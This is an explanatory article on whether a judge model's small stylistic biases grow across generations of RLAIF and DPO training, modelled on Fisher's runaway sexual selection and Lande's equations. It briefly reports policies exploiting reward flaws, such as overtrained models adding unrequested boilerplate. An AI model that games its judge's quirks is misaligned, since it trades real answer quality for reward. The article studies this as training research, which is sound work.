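# Training on AI Preferences: Can a Judge's Quirks Grow from One Model Generation to the Next?

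## How models are trained on the preferences of other models

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then usually give it preference training, in which the model writes several answers to the same request, a person or a model compares them, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. People compared the answers in early systems. Now another language model often does, and sometimes the model compares its own answers. Researchers call training on a model's comparisons reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that scores or compares its answers is called the judge.

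Suppose a judge slightly overrates some harmless feature of an answer, such as a bulleted layout, a favorite word or a closing line of reassurance. The policy, which is the model trained on the judge's preferences, will learn to use that feature a bit more than quality warrants. Such a feature is called a quirk, and it is a minor flaw in a single model. But the policy may then help train its successor, either by judging the successor's answers or by writing examples for it to copy. Each such cycle is a generation. Over several generations, the quirk might fade, settle at a modest level, or grow until almost every answer has it. Evolutionary biology has a detailed model of the last possibility, R. A. Fisher's runaway process, in which an ornament and the mating preference for it reinforce each other. Whether anything similar can happen to language models depends on how judges and policies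 affect each other.

### One round of preference training

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe before proposing a shortcut. The starting point is a model that has already learned from good example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Given a prompt $x$, this model writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the judge picks one. To turn many such choices into a numerical score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the scores:

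$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time.

Next, developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns an estimate of $r$. They choose the network's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner of each pair and $y_l$ is the loser. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often build the reward model from the SFT model by adding a last layer that produces a single number. So even in the ordinary recipe, the reward model may be closely related to the policy.

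The last step changes the policy $\pi$ so that its answers earn high reward, but charges it for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have departed from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of departure. Without this charge the policy could drift to strange answers on which the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring ones. The objective has an exact solution:

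$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one.

The division by $\beta$ in the exponent can turn a leaning that is hard to notice in the judge's individual choices into one that is quite visible in the policy. For example, a judge that picks an answer with bullet points over an equally good one without them 52.5% of the time gives bullets a bonus of 0.1 in Bradley–Terry terms. If the reference model uses bullets in 20% of its answers, $\beta$ is 0.1, and nothing else distinguishes the answers, the formula multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, about 2.7, and the optimal policy uses bullets 40% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it uses them 29% of the time. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real training stops somewhere short of the optimum and real answers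 differ in many ways at once.

The shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, and found that the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. The policy can then learn straight from the chosen and rejected answers. Its own probabilities supply the score of an answer:

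$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

An answer's score is positive if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if the policy gives it a lower one. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(s(y_w) - s(y_l))$, which is the loss for a reward model with $s$ in place of $r$.

Each DPO step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly. DPO aims at the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a reward model, so a judge that favors bullet points pushes the policy toward them equally under either method.

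### From human labels to AI labels

These formulas don't require the choices to come from people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers $y_1$ with the probability that a model does. According to the review, one of the key questions about the method is how bias in the model's preferences affects later learning.

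The method dates from 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised its answers against written principles (the "constitution") and revised them, and the revisions were used to train a second model. This second model wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model, usually one with pretraining only, was asked in a multiple-choice format which answer was less harmful. Each question included one of 16 principles, drawn at random, to guide the choice. The probabilities that the feedback model gave to options A and B were recorded, so that a near-even choice counted for less than a confident one. Bai and colleagues mixed the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with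 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the combined data and trained the policy against it.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than ones trained on human labels. But when Bai and colleagues trained for too long, the policy began adding boilerplate to most of its replies to hostile prompts, such as telling users that "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which nobody had written into the constitution as a goal. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did softer labels.

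Anthropic had not compared AI labels directly with human ones on every task. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made the comparison on three tasks, using a large version of PaLM 2 to label pairs and a much smaller version as the policy. They showed the labeller each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because labellers tend to favour an answer for its position. For summaries of Reddit posts, human evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy to the SFT model 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained on human labels. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred each half the time. Results for helpful dialogue were similar. AI labels did better on harmlessness, where evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless, against 76% with human labels and 64% for the SFT model. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than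 a tenth as much as human ones.

The study also included a labeller no larger than the policy, a case more relevant to the question of generations. On the summarisation task, the small PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one and 50% for guessing. Yet the policy trained on the small model's labels still beat the SFT model 68% of the time, and the difference from the 71% achieved with the large model's labels was not statistically significant. This is plausibly because random mistakes largely cancel over thousands of labels. Consistent biases do not cancel, however, and a win rate against the SFT model is a poor way to detect them.

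Lee and colleagues went further in helpful dialogue by dropping the reward model and having the labeller score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The same checkpoint (saved copy of a model) served as both the labeller and the starting policy. People preferred the result to the starting model 66% of the time, so a model can improve by both its own standards and people's, at least over one round. However, the labeller stayed fixed while training changed the policy. The team also noticed odd habits in its AI-trained summaries, several of which ended with "How do I get over this?" when the original post had asked nothing similar. A small blind comparison on 70 examples found no significant difference in quality between the two kinds of summary. Lee and colleagues still warn that a labeller's biases could pass into the labels and that training might then amplify them.

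### Who judges whom in current systems

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that shares the review's title, describes how AI feedback later spread from labelling pairs to rubric-based rewards, where a model grades answers against a written list of criteria. For mathematics and programming, developers now tend to use automatic checks where they can, such as a known answer or a suite of tests. They use judge models to score open-ended requests, where style can matter most.

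By the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek was using its own model to judge answers during training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. That was on a par with the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A majority vote over six tries raised the score to 89.6, and DeepSeek used this voting method to give the model feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions. Voting reduces random errors, but it does not remove any bias the model has, because all six votes come from the same model.

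Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tied the judge and policy together more closely. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system in which K2 writes answers to general prompts and also acts as the critic that ranks them in pairs. The critic is first trained on existing preference data. It ranks answers using rubrics, some of which are meant to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward. However, it may weigh most of the rubrics against its "internal priors", which would probably include any quirks. The critic keeps learning during training from K2's attempts at tasks with checkable answers, because Moonshot wanted to ground its more subjective judgments in objective evidence. This should make it a better judge of reasoning, but it is less clear that it would correct a preference for certain layouts or phrasing, since knowing that a solution to an equation is correct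 provides little information about whether to use bullet points.

Unlike the standard training objective, K2's penalizes the policy for departing from its own previous version, so the reference point moves along with the policy. A separate term works against this movement by rewarding K2 for fitting a set of hand-picked, high-quality examples.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes several links between K2.5 and its predecessor, K2. Moonshot continued K2.5's pretraining from a late checkpoint of K2. It then built the fine-tuning data from answers by K2, K2 Thinking (a reasoning version) and several in-house expert models, with some human annotation. K2 also served as the verifier for synthetic visual puzzles. For general tasks, Moonshot used generative reward models, which are language models that act as judges, to grade qualities such as the level of detail and aesthetic quality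 of K2.5's output. Moonshot varied the rubrics by task to keep K2.5 from overfitting to any one set of preferences.

DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), dropping separate scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy network itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations and gives very robust scores. Where quirks are concerned, it also removes a layer of separation between the policy and its judge, because any change to the policy's weights also changes the judge.

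Some companies also train their models with judges built by or on the models of other companies. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, describes a judge built on a small Qwen model from Alibaba that had been trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The judge compared each answer from Shopee's own model with a reference answer, and gave a reward of 1 if the answer was at least as good and 0 if it was worse. An outside judge had a less direct role in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which covers NVIDIA's Nemotron models and olympiad mathematics. In one step, NVIDIA selected 9,597 training problems of medium difficulty by keeping those that its model solved in one to three of four attempts, and a DeepSeek model judged which proofs counted as solutions. Grading a proof presumably leaves less room for taste than grading a chat.

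### How one generation can affect the next

A developer may use the same frozen judge again. Its preferences stay constant, so any growth has to come from the policy and depends largely on which reference model each round uses. If each round starts over with the original reference model, the best policy is the same every time, and the bullets in the earlier example stay at 40% of answers. If the newly trained policy becomes the next reference model, the odds of bullets multiply by 2.7 each round. The share of answers with bullets then rises from 20% to 40%, 65%, 83% and 93% over four rounds.

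An earlier model's outputs can also become training data for its successor. K2.5 learned from K2's answers, and Constitutional AI used revisions similarly within a single project. In DeepSeek-V4's final stage, a student model learns to match the word-by-word probabilities of more than ten specialist teachers, so it would easily pick up a habit the teachers share. Model-written text can also reach pretraining data through the public web, and DeepSeek filters out mass-produced machine text for this reason. In all these cases, the successor can pick up a quirk by imitation, even if no judge favors it.

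Finally, the judge may be the policy itself, or descend from an earlier model through its weights, outputs or labels. Only then can the judge's preference change along with the quirk. In the bullet example, if the bonus rose from 0.1 to 0.15 between rounds, the multiplier on the odds would rise from 2.7 to about 4.5, while a shrinking bonus would slow the growth. The outcome depends on how much, if at all, a model that has learned to produce a feature also comes to favour it when judging.

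## The runaway model of sexual selection

Fisher's runaway process depends on a link between having a trait and favoring it. The trait is a male ornament, such as the peacock's tail, and females are the ones that favor it. The tail takes energy to grow, makes flying harder and attracts predators. Charles Darwin argued that such ornaments evolve because females choose showy males, who then leave more offspring. But he did not have a good explanation for why this preference should last when it favors males that are worse at surviving. R. A. Fisher, the English statistician and geneticist, proposed one in 1915 and developed it in a 1930 book.

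### Fisher's argument

Fisher began with a preference that benefits the females who have it. Suppose males with slightly longer tails happen to be healthier. Females that choose them have healthier young, so the preference and the longer tails spread together. Once many females prefer long tails, long-tailed males also get more mates, regardless of how the tail affects their health. Females that mate with them have sons who inherit the tail and attract more mates. The preference can therefore keep spreading after tails have passed the length that is best for survival.

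Mate choice also causes the two traits to be inherited together. A female with a strong preference tends to mate with a long-tailed male, and their young get genes for both traits, although sons show only the tail and daughters only the preference. *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Costly Female Preferences* (Day, 2000) points out that females who choose conspicuous males are incidentally choosing males with unexpressed genes for the preference. *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection* (Veller, Muralidhar and Haig, 2020) describes the same effect at the level of the gene. A preference gene leads a female to choose a type of male that is unusually likely to carry another copy of that gene, so her choice helps the gene to spread.

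Fisher concluded that ornament and preference would "advance with ever increasing speed", in a passage reproduced by Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection*. He thought the speed would be proportional to the development already reached, which means exponential growth. He also thought this growth would soon stop, either because the harm to survival would grow until it balanced the advantage in mating, or because so few ornamented males would survive that the advantage would disappear.

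### Lande's equations

Fisher's published argument was mostly verbal, and theorists took half a century to confirm that a runaway could happen. According to *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (Mead and Arnold, 2004), Russell Lande did so in 1981. In 1982, Mark Kirkpatrick analyzed a simpler version with one gene for the ornament and one for the preference, and biologists often refer to the two versions together as the Lande–Kirkpatrick model. But Mead and Arnold note that models with only two genes can't produce a runaway. Lande's version lets many genes affect each trait, so the ornament and the preference can both keep changing in small steps.

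Lande assumed that males contribute nothing to their young except genes. He also assumed that every female mates and has the same expected number of young whatever her taste. Having a strong preference is therefore neither good nor bad for a female, and the average preference changes only because its genes travel with genes for the ornament. Let $z$ be the average size of the male ornament, $y$ the average female preference, and $s$ the strength of selection on the ornament. Each generation, the averages change by

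$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G\,s, \qquad \Delta y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,B\,s$$

$G$ is the genetic variance of the ornament, or how much males differ in it because of their genes. If $G$ is zero, the next generation of males will look the same however strongly females choose. $B$ is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. It is positive if animals with genes for a bigger ornament also tend to have genes for a stronger preference. The factor of one half arises because selection acts only on fathers.

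Selection on the ornament is the sum of a push from females and a pull from survival. Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, restate Lande's results for relative preferences, where a female prefers males who exceed the current average by some amount. In that case

$$s = b\,y - c\,(z - \theta)$$

where $b$ is the strength of sexual selection, $c$ is the strength of natural selection, and $\theta$ is the ornament size at which males survive best. The further the average ornament is from $\theta$, the harder natural selection pulls it back.

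Evolution stops when $s = 0$, which happens whenever

$$z = \theta + \frac{b}{c}\,y$$

For any average preference, there is an ornament size at which the gain in mates offsets the loss in survival. These equilibria form a line, so there is no single resting point. In this model, a preference doesn't reduce the fitness of the individual that has it, so selection doesn't favor any point on the line over another.

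Whether a population returns to the line or leaves it depends on what one generation of change does to $s$. Putting the new averages into the formula for selection gives

$$s' = b\left(y + \tfrac{1}{2}Bs\right) - c\left(z + \tfrac{1}{2}Gs - \theta\right) = s\left[1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(bB - cG)\right]$$

Every generation multiplies selection by the same factor. If the factor is below 1, selection fades and the population settles on the line. If it is above 1, selection gets stronger with every step away from the line, and the population runs away. A runaway therefore requires

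$$\frac{B}{G} > \frac{c}{b}$$

The left side is how far the average preference rises when the average ornament grows by one unit. The right side is how far the average preference has to rise for the extra push from females to match the extra pull from natural selection.

For example, with $G = 1$, $b = 0.5$, $c = 0.2$ and $\theta = 0$, the threshold $c/b$ is 0.4. The population starts with no exaggeration, $z = 0$, and a modest preference, $y = 1$, so selection starts at 0.5. The factor is 0.95 when $B = 0.2$ and 1.05 when $B = 0.6$.

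| Generation | Ornament, $B = 0.2$ | Preference, $B = 0.2$ | Ornament, $B = 0.6$ | Preference, $B = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 52 | 32 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 653 | 393 |

With the weaker covariance, the population settles at $z = 5$ and $y = 2$. With the stronger one, it never settles, and the distance from the starting point soon doubles about every 14 generations. (Real animals would of course die out long before the ornament reached 653.)

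The stable case also ends with a large ornament that lowers survival. If $B$ were zero, so that the preference stayed at 1, the ornament would stop at 2.5. A covariance half as large as a runaway needs would double that. At $B = 0.36$, still below the threshold, the population would end up at $z = 25$ and $y = 10$. So neither an extreme ornament nor the joint growth of ornament and preference proves that there was a runaway. Accelerating growth distinguishes a runaway, but it is hard to see early on. After ten generations in the example, the ornament measures 2.0 in the stable case and 3.1 in the runaway.

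Under the same equations, a population that starts on the other side of the line, where females prefer smaller ornaments than males have, will evolve smaller ornaments. Above the threshold, the ornaments will shrink at increasing speed.

### More of a trait, or a particular amount

Relative preferences have no fixed target, because the standard rises with the average male. Lande also considered absolute preferences, where each female has a favorite ornament size whatever other males look like. The push from females is then proportional to $y - z$, the gap between the average favorite and the average male, so it shrinks as males catch up. *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism* (Lande and Arnold, 1985) shows that this raises the threshold for a runaway by exactly 1. In the example, $B/G$ would have to exceed 1.4 instead of 0.4, which means the average favorite would have to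 change faster than the average ornament.

This condition is hard to meet. If $H$ is the genetic variance of the preference, the covariance $B$ must satisfy $B^2 \le GH$. For $B/G$ to reach 1.4, the genetic variance in females' favorite size would therefore have to be about twice that in males' actual size, even if the two traits were perfectly correlated. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, likewise found that absolute preferences need very large differences between females to cause a runaway. Open-ended preferences, where a bigger ornament is always more attractive, were particularly prone to a runaway.

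Lande and Arnold asked whether a runaway could still happen if females also grew a version of the ornament. Males and females share many genes, so selection for long tails in males usually lengthens female tails too, even if this only harms the females. They found that natural selection against the female ornament slows a runaway. It doesn't change the condition for starting one, as long as the preference and the ornament have no genes in common.

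### When choosing has a cost

Free preferences are the assumption that biologists have questioned most. A female who inspects many males spends time and energy on it, and may end up without a suitable mate. Suppose that natural selection favors having no preference, with a strength $k$ that plays the same role for preferences as $c$ does for ornaments. The equations become

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G s - B k y\right), \qquad \Delta y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(B s - H k y\right)$$

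Unless the two traits are perfectly correlated, both changes are zero only if $s = 0$ and $y = 0$. The line of equilibria has shrunk to one point, where there is no preference and males are at their survival optimum.

Even a small cost does this, but it may take a long time. With $k = 0.01$ and $H = 1$ in the stable example, the ornament still grows for about 40 generations and reaches 3.6, then declines to below 1 by generation 200. The preference peaks earlier, at about 1.5 near generation 28. Anyone who watched only the first 25 generations would see the ornament and the preference growing together, with no sign that both would disappear.

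Direct selection against the preference also makes a runaway harder to start, since $bB$ must now exceed roughly $cG + kH$, not just $cG$. The example with $B = 0.6$ easily meets this condition and still runs away, though more slowly. In a fuller analysis, Hall and colleagues also found that direct selection on the preference makes a runaway less likely, but still possible if choosy females and ornamented males pair up often enough.

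Some models with costs in Mead and Arnold's review have a single resting point, sometimes with no ornament, as here. Others have several resting points or none, and in some of them the population cycles forever between periods of elaboration and decline.

### Drift along the line

If choosing is free, or nearly so, chance has a large role in where a population ends up. Each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' genes, so the averages wander a little, a process known as genetic drift. In the stable case, selection corrects any movement away from the line of equilibria, but nothing corrects movement along it. Isolated populations that start out identical will slowly spread out along the line. In the notation used above, Lande's result for the variance of their average ornaments after $t$ generations is approximately

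$$\operatorname{Var}(z) \approx \frac{H\,(1 - r^2)\,t}{N_e\,\left(c/b - B/G\right)^2}$$

where $r$ is the genetic correlation between ornament and preference and $N_e$ is the effective population size. The spread grows with time and is smaller in large populations. It also becomes very large as $B/G$ gets close to the runaway threshold. In the stable example, with $H = 1$ and populations of 1,000, the average ornaments would have a standard deviation of 4.9 after 1,000 generations. That is as large as the ornament itself.

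Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, simulated this process with absolute preferences. They started pairs of identical populations at the survival optimum and recorded how often females from one would still accept males from the other. In one typical setting, with 1,000 animals in each population, 9% of pairs were substantially isolated after 2,000 generations and about 45% after 10,000. With 5,000 animals in each population, about 10% of pairs were substantially isolated after 10,000 generations. Individual pairs often drifted apart and then back together. None of these populations was running away, and differences in surroundings did not explain why one population in a pair had larger ornaments than the other.

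Uyeda and colleagues also studied costly preferences in finite populations. The line became a long, thin cloud instead of shrinking straight to a point, as drift spread the populations out and selection drew them back. With a very small cost, populations of 1,000 could still differ by nearly six standard deviations in their average ornament.

### Where the variation comes from

All of these results treat $G$ and $B$ as constants, but selection tends to reduce the genetic variation it acts on. If every male has the same genes for tail length, $G$ is zero and tails stop evolving. If every female has the same preference, $B$ is zero and the preference stops evolving, although it can still drive changes in tail length. Lande assumed that mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of genes between generations) replace the variation that selection removes.

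Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, dropped this assumption and let the genetics evolve. They simulated 10,000 animals, with 100 genes for each trait, for 10,000 generations. Each female could inspect up to 5, 20 or 100 males. With absolute preferences, choice could increase the inherited variation in the ornament if females' tastes varied more than males' ornaments. Females with extreme tastes then kept males with extreme ornaments in the breeding population. With relative preferences and no natural selection, the genetic correlation never rose above 0.02, and the ornament lost much of its inherited variation.

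The covariance between preference and trait depended strongly on how many males each female saw. A female who meets only a few has little choice, so mating is close to random and little covariance builds up. Across the 20 species for which Roff and Fairbairn found counts, females inspected 4.5 males on average, and in half of those species they inspected fewer than three.

### How well the model fits animals

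Roff and Fairbairn also used their simulations to check Lande's condition. Every generation, they put the evolved variances and covariances into his formula and compared its prediction with what happened. With absolute preferences, the formula never predicted a runaway and none occurred. With relative preferences and no natural selection on males, it always predicted one, and the average ornament moved about 167 standard deviations.

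The genetic correlation was close to zero in the runs that gave that second result, so most of the movement probably came from a constant preference and not from the feedback that Fisher described. If females prefer males with above-average ornaments and survival doesn't pull the ornament back, it will keep growing forever, even if the preference never gets any stronger.

When Roff and Fairbairn combined relative preferences with natural selection, the formula predicted runaways poorly. It predicted some in populations whose females saw at most five males, but none happened. When females could see 20 or 100 males, it predicted runaways in only 15% of cases, but Roff and Fairbairn counted one in every case. Those populations were heading for extinction because hardly any males survived to mate. Their average preference had barely changed, so some may have been moving toward a distant equilibrium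 that a finite population would go extinct before reaching. Roff and Fairbairn raise the possibility of such an equilibrium for an infinite population.

From these simulations they conclude that mate choice alone is very unlikely to produce a genetic correlation above 0.2, and that most correlations are probably below 0.1. If ornament and preference have equal genetic variance, $B/G$ equals the correlation. A runaway with relative preferences would then need $b/c$, the strength of sexual selection relative to natural selection, to be at least 5 at a correlation of 0.2 and at least 10 at a correlation of 0.1.

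Measurements in animals are too imprecise to settle the matter. Roff and Fairbairn found four estimates of the correlation with both traits on the same scale. Two came from the collared flycatcher, one close to zero (standard error 0.17) and the other 0.29 (standard error 0.32). The other two were 0.16 in the wax moth (standard error 0.07) and 0.51 in the Texas field cricket (standard error 0.17). *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons* reports correlations in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* between female preference and the attractiveness of the males' waxy surface chemicals. All were positive, as Fisher's argument predicts, but none was statistically significant.

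Other studies point to a stronger link. Uyeda and colleagues cite experiments in which breeders selected males for their ornaments, and female preferences had also shifted a few generations later. They used these results to justify correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 in their simulations, far above what Roff and Fairbairn consider plausible.

*The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection* (2014), a meta-analysis, found that such correlations are rare and weak overall, and suggests that Fisher's mechanism works only intermittently. But *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection* (2016) argues that most experiments were too small to detect a correlation. These data can't easily distinguish a weak correlation from a badly measured one, so the meta-analysis is better evidence against strong correlations than against modest ones.

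Mark Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton argued in 1997 that the whole indirect route is weak. A preference gains from good genes in the offspring only through the links from preference to ornament and from ornament to overall fitness, so the gain is weak if either link is. A small direct disadvantage of choosing could then outweigh the gain. Mead and Arnold find this argument plausible, and they apply it mainly to the idea that ornaments advertise good genes. They do not regard it as settled, partly because hardly anyone had measured direct selection on preferences, and partly because animals might evolve ways of choosing that avoid the disadvantages.

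Strong preferences don't always change the trait they target. In *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, Roff (2025) bred one set of lines from males that females preferred and another from males picked at random. Females cared a lot about how much time a male spent calling, and Roff measured strong selection on calling time, but it did not change over the experiment. Volume, chirp rate and other parts of the song did change. A model with one ornament and one preference can't capture this, because selection on one trait also acts on others that vary with it.

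Mead and Arnold think stable outcomes may be the most common in nature, since they require less extreme genetic values. The evidence on correlations seems to support this view. That evidence is compatible with exaggerated ornaments, which stable populations can also have, but biologists still lack a well-measured case in which an ornament and the preference for it sped up each other's evolution.

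### Runaways that need no link between genes

Lande's condition requires preferences to rise when ornaments do, for whatever reason. Moore and colleagues modelled a runaway of the same form in fights between males, where males back down from rivals with larger weapons or badges, and signal size reflects body size. As bodies grow, losing a fight becomes more dangerous, which makes a large signal more valuable. The covariance between signal and body size takes the place of $B$. Moore and colleagues expect it to be larger than the covariance from mate choice, because some of the same genes affect both signal and body size. In Fisher's process, different genes affect the ornament and the preference, and recombination keeps breaking up the association that mate choice creates between them.

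Learning can also make preferences change with ornaments. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) argues that flexible preferences, which depend on an animal's social surroundings, can start Fisher's process and strengthen it. If females learn their preferences from the males around them, and the average preference rises by $L$ whenever the average ornament rises by one unit, then $L$ replaces $B/G$ in the equations above. A runaway then requires $L$ to exceed $c/b$, and can occur even if the genetic covariance is zero.

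Many young birds learn what a mate should look like from the parents that raise them, which biologists call sexual imprinting. Imprinting can lead birds to prefer traits more extreme than their parents' traits, whereas a simple preference for the parents' appearance would tend to keep ornaments as they are. Carel ten Cate and colleagues showed this in 2006 by painting the beaks of zebra finch parents so that mother and father had different colors. When the sons grew up, they preferred females whose beaks were more extreme than their mother's, in the direction away from their father's. Psychologists call this effect peak shift and also see it in other kinds of learning, where an animal that has learned to tell two things apart often responds most strongly to an exaggerated version of the one it favors.

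The experiment tested the sons' preferences but did not track how beaks would change over many generations of such choices. In theory, the long-term effect depends on how the exaggeration scales with the trait. Suppose the young always prefer a trait larger than their parents' by a fixed amount, $\delta$. Female choice then pushes the ornament up with constant strength $b\delta$, and the ornament settles at $\theta + (b/c)\,\delta$, where natural selection balances the push. Without natural selection, the ornament grows forever at a steady pace. Its growth speeds up only if the exaggeration increases with the trait by enough to overcome natural selection.

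## The same model written for a training loop

Bailey and Moore's runaway by learning needs only choosers who favor more of a trait and whose tastes change as the trait changes. A loop in which language models judge one another could meet both conditions. If it does, the same equations can describe it, with a policy's answers replacing the males and a judge replacing the females. The version below uses invented numbers for illustration, and nobody seems to have fitted it or a similar model to a real training run.

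| Sexual selection | Training loop | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the ornament | Average level of a quirk in the policy's answers | $z$ |
| Variation in the ornament | Variance of the quirk from answer to answer | $\sigma^2$ |
| Strength of the preference | The judge's weight on the quirk: the extra reward for one more unit of it | $w$ |
| Natural selection | The pull of the reference model, and of real task success | $\beta$ and $c$ |
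| Covariance between preference and ornament ($B/G$) | Change in the next judge's weight when the policy's average rises by one unit | $\eta$ |

The quirk can be any trait that varies by degree, such as length. Suppose length is measured in standard deviations, so that $\sigma^2 = 1$, and its average starts at zero. If two answers are equally good but one standard deviation apart in length, a judge with a weight of 0.2 picks the longer one 55% of the time. If $\eta = 0.5$ and the policy's average length rises by one standard deviation, the next generation's judge has a weight of 0.7 and picks the longer answer 67% of the time.

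This judge favors the longer of two answers, however long both are. Open-ended preferences like this were particularly prone to a runaway in Hall and colleagues' analysis.

### One round of training

The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. For any policy, the training objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times that policy's divergence from this optimum, so no other policy can do better.

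Suppose the amount of the quirk in the reference model's answers, $x$, follows a bell curve with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the judge's reward is $wx$ plus terms unrelated to the quirk. Multiplying the two factors and completing the square gives

$$e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\cdot e^{wx/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-\mu-w\sigma^2/\beta)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This is the same bell curve with its center moved by $w\sigma^2/\beta$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $w = 0.2$, the average rises by 0.1. Lande's equation for the ornament also multiplies variance by selection, but it includes a factor of one half that drops out here because an answer doesn't have two parents.

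If all answers have the same length, the judge can't select on length, so the average length doesn't change. This is true even without assuming a bell curve. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that as $1/\beta$ increases, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among the policy's answers. Real training follows this model only approximately. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the exponential reweighting an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for departure.

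### Four kinds of loop

The outcome over many rounds depends on whether the developer replaces the reference model and whether the judge inherits anything from the policy. If the reference model stays fixed and the judge is frozen, the average goes to 0.1 and stays there, just as the bullets stayed at 40%.

Some developers freeze the judge. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on language models for chemistry, did so because a shifting reward can destabilize training. But if the anchor is replaced each round, even a frozen judge raises the average by 0.1 per round, to 1.0 after ten, because the penalty applies only to that round's change. The rewards add up across rounds, so ten rounds at $\beta = 2$ give the same result as one round at $\beta = 0.2$.

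The penalties barely reflect this movement. The divergence between two bell curves of equal variance is the squared distance between their averages divided by $2\sigma^2$. Each step of 0.1 therefore produces a divergence of 0.005, and all ten sum to 0.05, whereas the final policy's divergence from the original model is 0.5. The square root of the divergence does add up from round to round, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) assumed in its analysis of repeated preference training.

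Developers still have reasons to replace the anchor. According to *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), the training signal can fade if the original model would almost never write the preferred answers. The drawback, described in *TPMM-DPO* (2026), is that a bias in one policy carries over into the next round's objective.

If the anchor stays fixed and the judge inherits from the last policy, the judge's weight is always 0.2 plus $\eta$ times that policy's average. The first policy's average of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.25. The second policy then averages 0.125, the third averages 0.131, and the averages settle near 0.133. Each full turn of the loop multiplies a change in the quirk by the loop gain, $\eta\sigma^2/\beta$, which is 0.25 here. With a fixed anchor, the quirk diverges only if the loop gain exceeds 1.

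If the developer replaces the anchor and the judge also inherits, the weight and the policy's step both grow by 25% a round. After ten rounds the average is about 3.3 and the weight is 1.9. At that weight, the judge picks the longer answer 87% of the time when the two answers differ in length by one standard deviation.

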